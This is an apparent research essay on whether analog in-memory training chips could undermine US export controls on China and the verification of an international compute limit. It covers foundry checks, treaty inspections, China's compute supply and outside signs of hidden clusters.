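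A test for training features would be more direct but easier to evade. It could look at whether a chip can read its arrays in both directions or change many cells at once. But NeuRRAM, an inference chip, can already read in both directions. A seller could evade the test by disabling a feature and letting the buyer restore it.

### A density test that includes planar chips

BIS could also count planar dies in the performance density formula. This would work well for all-planar analog chips if their analog arithmetic counted toward TPP. The 115-array chip would have a density of about 16 if its die covered 300 mm², and the larger dies in the trillion-weight example would reach 400, compared with 19 for an H100. Microcontrollers, display drivers and power-management chips do far too little arithmetic to reach the minimum TPP of 1,600, so the change would affect almost no ordinary mature-node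 products.

Including planar area everywhere would create a new loophole for digital chips. The quarter-sized H100 described earlier has a TPP of about 3,960 on roughly 204 mm² of silicon. If a designer added 470 mm² of empty 28 nm silicon to the package, its density would fall below 5.92 and it would drop out of the strictest tier. The rule probably excludes planar dies partly to prevent this kind of padding. BIS could avoid the problem by calculating density separately for each die that does arithmetic, or by counting planar area only when every die in the package is planar.

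Both fixes would change legal duties without giving anyone a new way to find violations. A clear definition is enough for an honest exporter, but a 28 nm foundry could still believe a misleading description of a chip. To catch a repeat of the Sophgo case, someone would have to examine the design.

### Checks at mature foundries

Extending the present foundry rule to 28 nm would not work without changes, because an analog chip would nearly always stay under the 30-billion-transistor limit. With one transistor per cell and two cells per weight, the 1.25 billion weights on each large die need 2.5 billion transistors, plus those in the surrounding circuits. Even the largest printable 28 nm die would hold only about 13 billion transistors at typical densities.

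Checking for large areas of analog memory would work better. The foundry knows when a customer orders embedded ReRAM, because it has to add the memory layers. The 115-array chip has about 60 million cells, while the Nordic wireless chip that TechInsights examined has about 12 million. A rule could require foundries to examine dies with more than, say, 50 million ReRAM cells and to report those with converters throughout the arrays. A designer can't easily hide this pattern, since the converters and drivers have to sit at the edges of each array. The rule wouldn't affect most current customers for embedded memory.

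The check would miss some designs. Capacitor cells need no special memory layers, so the foundry would have to recognise them from the circuit layout. A customer could also have another site add the memory, as NeuRRAM's designers did. The foundry might still notice thousands of repeated blocks with converters and exposed contacts, but image sensors also have large arrays and many converters, so a reviewer would need some skill to tell the two kinds of chip apart.

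The administrative burden depends heavily on how many designs need review. For the January 2025 foundry rule, which covers a handful of advanced foundries, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated 375 additional licence applications a year and 1,704 other submissions. A presumption that every 28 nm chip is an AI accelerator would affect far more companies and products, nearly all of them irrelevant to AI training. A trigger based on memory cells might add only a few dozen reviews a year at first, though the number would grow if ordinary products adopted larger ReRAM arrays.

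Companies objected to the 2022 rule on grounds that would be stronger at mature nodes. One said the rule affected tens of millions of components, software packages and technologies, each of which needed analysis or marking. Others warned that small firms would refuse lawful business because they could not understand the rules, and that foreign manufacturers would replace American tools to escape US jurisdiction. The last objection is more serious at 28 nm than at 5 nm because manufacturers have more alternatives to American equipment. BIS has so far rejected requests to exclude lower-level items from its direct product rules, arguing that some of them are useful at any level of technology.

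### Allied countries' rules

Many mature foundries are outside the United States, in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and Israel. If their governments do not control analog chips, the United States has to rely on its direct product rules, and local officials have no domestic law to enforce. The original 3A090 was a unilateral US control. BIS said in 2023 that it would submit the entry to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty countries that maintains a shared list of sensitive goods. However, Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block the entry.

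The entries for data converters and neural computers come from the shared list, so allied governments already have versions of them. If those governments agreed that neural computers include analog training chips, they could control the chips without adding a new entry. They would also need to agree on what counts as a component and on a minimum size, or the entry might cover laboratory arrays with a few thousand weights.

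Another model is the US control on cryogenic chips, which are useful in quantum computing. The eCFR entry covers CMOS chips designed to run at or below 4.5 kelvin, whatever their process node. It applies worldwide, but a licence exception covers exports to countries with equivalent controls. An entry for analog chips could use the same structure, which would give foundry countries a reason to adopt the same control without waiting for Russia's consent.

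## What changes for controls on China and for a worldwide limit on training

Fab-level controls serve two aims, and analog chips affect them differently. The United States uses the controls to slow China, and they can still do that if China evades them a good deal, because their success depends on the gap between Chinese and American compute. A worldwide limit on training can tolerate much less evasion, because one hidden cluster can break it and any government that signed the agreement could be hiding one.

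Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, describes how the AI developer Anthropic and many supporters of tight export controls on China link them to a shared limit on AI development. They think AI systems that build their own successors may be near, and dangerous enough to justify limiting the speed of frontier development. In their view, the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too, and export controls make such a shared limit possible.

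### What Chinese factories could add

Checks by foreign foundries don't cover factories that China owns. SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip all run mature nodes, and a Chinese designer can order from them without any foreign company seeing the design. If BIS restored the analog clause in 3A090, TSMC would need a licence to make an analog training chip for a Chinese customer, but the customer could take the design to a foundry in Shanghai instead.

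Equipment controls could stop those factories from making analog training chips, but only if the controls were extremely harsh. The analog part of the trillion-weight system described earlier needs between 8 and 180 wafers. Cutting off enough American tools and parts to deny China 180 mature-node wafers would first stop it from making chips for cars and washing machines.

Fast digital processors are much scarcer in China than in the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of compute is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. Analog arrays are therefore more attractive to China than to the United States, since they would let a developer use cheap wafers to get more training out of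 scarce accelerators.

Even so, the arrays would not close China's compute gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips operating at Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, match about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If those chips ran as efficiently as the H100s in the earlier examples, the site could train a trillion-weight model on ten trillion tokens in about three weeks without analog hardware. Mixed-precision training with the arrays could cut that to one week at best, because digital processors must still do a third of the matrix arithmetic. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, so a threefold gain would still leave the Chinese site far behind.

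Horinger holds only part of Huawei's output. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 of the older 910Bs by the end of March 2026. They rate a 910C at 0.76 of an H100. If a 910B, which has one die instead of two, does half as much as a 910C, all the chips sold add up to a little over 900,000 H100-equivalents.

### What China gets from abroad

Chinese developers can also import chips under licence, rent them in other countries, or buy smuggled ones. Each of these sources is comparable in size to Huawei's output or could quickly become so.

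Licensed imports became easier in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies easily with a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100's, and AMD's MI325X qualifies with about 20,900. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them, and shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before export.

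An analog training chip could not use this route, because the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. A product with no American customers would also have a quota of zero. If analog arithmetic counts toward TPP, such a chip would still face the presumption of denial.

So far, under the policy, BIS has approved many more chips than have shipped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences that BIS granted between December 2025 and May 2026, listed as "Approved, not shipped". Beijing is part of the reason. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the US allows Chinese buyers up to 100,000 chips each, but that most of each buyer's allowance has to stay outside the mainland.

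Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of these chips and had since stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

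Renting compute overseas has been more important. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's rented overseas compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Renting was legal because BIS had held since 2009 that selling cloud computing is not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

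The forecast for 2027 dates from October, and the November 2026 rule may well have made it obsolete. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to firms with Chinese headquarters or parent companies. Morrison Foerster point out that data centres linked to work as one count together, and that operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

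The smuggled supply is the hardest to estimate. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate it at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That would be about 1.2 million chips if all were H100s, and the equivalent of more H100s if many are newer models.

Their public evidence is suggestive but does not establish that total. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports shipping to China, but much of this difference arises because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far more than an ordinary server. Some of the remaining evidence is available only to the analysts' subscribers.

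### How much analog could narrow the gap by 2030

Rhodium Group modelled the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington takes a transactional approach and lets China rent compute through American cloud companies, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to between 3 and 5 by 2030. If Washington enforces its controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences, the ratio rises to 12 in 2027. After that, it depends mostly on how fast China's own factories expand, reaching 17 in 2030 if they expand slowly and falling to 5 if they expand quickly.

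Analog arrays would matter most if the ratio is 17. If Chinese developers use half of their compute for training and analog arrays triple what that half can do, their effective compute doubles and the ratio falls to 8.5. With very long texts, the arrays increase what the training half can do by a factor of only about 1.9, so the ratio falls to about 12.

Both results assume conditions that favor analog. They assume that Chinese companies attach arrays to every training processor within four years, using cells much better than any that foundries now sell, and that American developers don't use the same technology. If both sides adopted it equally, the ratio would go back to 17.

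Analog chips might increase China's training compute sooner by a less direct route. Chips that only run trained models could take over some of the inference now done on China's digital accelerators. If they took over all of it, in the same half-and-half example, the compute left for training would double even if no one had solved analog training. The rules on training chips would not cover this at all, although today's analog inference chips are still far too small for large language models.

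If the aim is to slow China, its access to rented, imported and smuggled Nvidia chips matters more over the next few years than analog training does. The rented supply alone is already larger than everything Huawei had sold by March.

### Counting the factories

A worldwide limit would give inspectors access to factories inside China, which export controls cannot provide. The number of factories would then become important.

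Inspecting the leading edge would be manageable. TSMC, Samsung, SMIC and Intel probably have two or three dozen factories between them that make chips at 7 nm or below. The industry association SEMI lists more than 1,500 chip facilities and production lines of all kinds, and its forecast of capacity for 2025 shows how small a part the leading edge is:

| Process | Monthly capacity (million wafers, counted as 200 mm wafers) |
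|---|---|
| 7 nm and below | 2.2 |
| 8 to 45 nm | 15 |
| 50 nm and above | 14 |

These figures include memory chips, so not all of the older capacity could make analog processors. Still, extending inspection from leading-edge lines to all production lines would multiply the monitored capacity by about 14.

Random checks on finished wafers would be a poor way to find a hidden order of analog training chips. Production lines above 7 nm can make the equivalent of about 155 million 300 mm wafers a year, so a hidden order of 180 wafers would be one wafer in 860,000. Inspectors would have to examine 1% of all output, or 1.5 million wafers a year, to have an 84% chance of catching at least one wafer from the order.

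Reviewing designs would take far less work. Every design needs its own set of masks, the patterned plates that print each layer, so it would need only one review however many wafers the customer orders. TSMC made nearly 12,000 different products in 2024. If a specialist needed a day to check each layout for large memory arrays ringed by converters, about 55 people could check a year's products. The whole industry might need a few hundred. That would not be an unusual staff for an arms-control body. The International Atomic Energy Agency has fewer than 300 inspectors for roughly 1,300 nuclear sites and other locations.

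Trust is a bigger problem than staffing. Foundries would have to show foreign inspectors their customers' most valuable secrets, and a cheating state could supply false files. Inspectors could check for false files by comparing a few finished dies with the declared layouts under a microscope. Random sampling would then be useful again, at a much smaller scale.

They would also need to cover research lines. A pilot line at a university or national institute could fill an order of 8 to 180 wafers, and a separate laboratory can add the memory cells afterwards, as happened with NeuRRAM. A state could build a small 28 nm line in secret far more easily than a leading-edge factory, because a 28 nm line needs no EUV machine and there is a large trade in second-hand tools for old processes.

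### What treaty proposals assume about chips

Recent proposals for verification, like Barnett's, rely heavily on the supply chain for digital chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Parties would place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored site, and inspectors would watch AI chip production.

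That draft does cover new hardware. It restricts research into more efficient AI chips and the fabrication of AI-relevant chips. These restrictions may be the treaty's most effective measure against analog training, since nobody yet has an analog training chip to hide. They would be hard to apply fairly, because the same laboratories develop analog chips for cameras and medical devices, and a ban would have to separate training research from inference research when one array can often do both.

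The limit of 16 H100s also needs a rule for converting analog chips to H100 equivalents. Measured by TPP, two of the 1.25-billion-weight dies from the earlier example would exceed the limit if analog arithmetic counts, and any number of them would be exempt if it does not.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use security features inside AI chips or monitoring devices attached to the chips, and a secretly made analog chip would have neither. The other three, which include protection for whistleblowers, depend on people and would work with any kind of chip.

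### Signs outside the factory

If factory checks miss the analog dies, inspectors can still look for the rest of the system. How much of it remains visible depends on where the weight gradients are computed. The table compares three ways to carry out the trillion-weight run in 23 days, assuming that digital processors run at full speed:

| | All digital | Mixed precision | Training inside the arrays |
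|---|---|---|---|
| H100-class processors | 30,000 | 10,000 | Few or none |
| Power | About 37 MW | About 13 MW | Perhaps 1 or 2 MW |
| Mature-node wafers for the arrays | None | 8 to 180 | Probably a few hundred |
| Evidence at this scale | Routine | Simulated up to 124 million weights | No large language model, even in simulation |

With mixed precision, the 10,000 digital processors are the best sign of hidden analog arrays. They come from a few leading-edge factories, and inspectors would already be tracking them under a treaty. The inspectors could assume that every processor does three times its rated work and cut each country's allowance accordingly. They would not need to find any analog chips, but owners without hidden arrays would lose capacity too.

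Network equipment would also be conspicuous. The 800 analog dies in the earlier example together send out about 520 terabytes a second, which would fill about 10,000 network ports of 400 gigabits a second, roughly as many as a cluster of 10,000 GPUs uses. A designer could reduce the number of ports by packing the dies closely together, but would then need advanced packaging or unusual circuit boards.

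Purchases of analog-to-digital converters are a weak sign of analog training. A trillion weights in 4,096-by-4,096 arrays, with one converter for every 64 columns, need about 3.8 million fast converters. Anyone who bought that many as separate parts would attract attention, but in a finished design the converters are on the same die as the arrays, so nobody buys them separately. Memory purchases are little better as a sign, because the 16 terabytes needed for the optimiser and gradient totals would fit in a few racks of ordinary servers.

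Customs data wouldn't help much either. Nanos and colleagues could pick out probable AI servers because the servers are so expensive. A 28 nm wafer costs roughly $3,000, so 180 of them are worth about half a million dollars, little more than one of those servers.

Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling towers and chillers on Horinger's roofs, calculated how much heat they could remove, and arrived at 286 megawatts for four buildings. Water vapour above a tower and blurred fan blades suggested which buildings were running. Cottier and Bye excluded another part of the campus because its roofs had too little cooling for AI servers.

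A 13-megawatt cluster would be much harder to pick out, since thousands of ordinary data centres are about that size. Estimates of its compute based on power use would also be wrong. Cottier and Bye had to assume which Huawei chips filled the buildings, and even with good sales estimates their range spans a factor of four. Hidden analog arrays could add another factor of three. If training inside the arrays worked, the cluster would need only one or two megawatts, no more than a large office building uses, and neither satellites nor a count of digital processors would reveal much.

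How much analog chips matter also depends on where the limit is set. A run of $10^{24}$ operations takes 100 H100s about ten months. Analog arrays could do it in a little over three, and they would fit on one wafer if their cells were dense, or on fewer than twenty if they were not. But 100 H100s draw only about as much power as a supermarket, so hiding them for ten months is not much harder than hiding them for three, and many H100s are already missing from official records. At a limit this low, existing digital chips are a bigger problem than analog ones.

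### How long the chokepoints will last

Ansari and Barnett both expect hardware controls to become less workable over time, and analog training looks like a good example. But its effect is small compared with that of progress in software. At the rates Barnett collects, mixed-precision training could gain at most the equivalent of three months to one year of software progress.

Timing also weakens the example. Given the lead times estimated earlier, a useful training chip built from existing ReRAM might reach volume production around 2029, and one that needs a new cell might do so between 2034 and 2036. By the estimate Ansari cites, meters inside digital chips could be widespread between 2032 and 2034 if work began now. The chip that needs a new cell would therefore probably arrive after the meters, and the digital processors in a mixed-precision system would contain them.

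A treaty can respond to better software by lowering its limit, but developers who train inside the arrays would no longer need the processors it counts. The pessimists would then be right about analog chips in particular. Training this way requires a new cell and a method that has not yet trained a large language model, so the mid-2030s is a more reasonable guess for its arrival than 2029. AI-assisted research could speed up the search for both, but a factory would still have to run wafers and test how the cells age.

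Somala and Bye give good reasons to think that controls on the digital supply chain will stay effective until then, at least against China. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. China's own advanced lithography machines will probably not arrive before then, and Huawei plans to bring stacked logic dies to its Ascend chips only in 2030, two years after Nvidia's reported date. Even the fast analog route leaves little time to change this. If the supporters of tight controls are right that the decisive period is months away, analog training will not be ready in time.

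A four-year lag is less reassuring for a worldwide limit, because four-year-old chips are H100s, and a hidden cluster of those can do a lot of training. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others also argue that tighter controls push China to develop its own technology. If this is true of digital chips, it is probably true of analog ones too, since China has plenty of mature-node factories and several of the leading research groups.

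These weaknesses are a reason to prefer controls on data centres and developers, and the November rule is a step in that direction. BIS says the rule is meant to align remote access with the existing limits on physical shipments (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). The rule would already cover a large mixed-precision system in Malaysia that served a Chinese firm. The system's 10,000 H100-class processors alone have a combined TPP of about 158 million, 13 times the threshold, so regulators would not need to decide whether the analog arrays count.

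The rule also has gaps. A Chinese firm could rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites and stay below the threshold, though it could not easily use them all for one training run. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule counts only chips that fall under 3A090 and a related entry for computers, so a cluster that trained entirely inside analog arrays could fall outside it under the narrow reading. It also does not cover a Chinese company using Chinese chips in China.

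Under a treaty, inspectors could enter that data centre. They could open the server racks and see what is drawing power without knowing which foundry made the chips, and without waiting for meters or new equipment. They would need to know where to look, though, and a 13-megawatt mixed-precision cluster is harder to find than a 37-megawatt digital one. Developers may be a better source of evidence, because a trillion-weight analog system would take years of work by chip designers, memory specialists and people who know how to train large models, any of whom could report the project.
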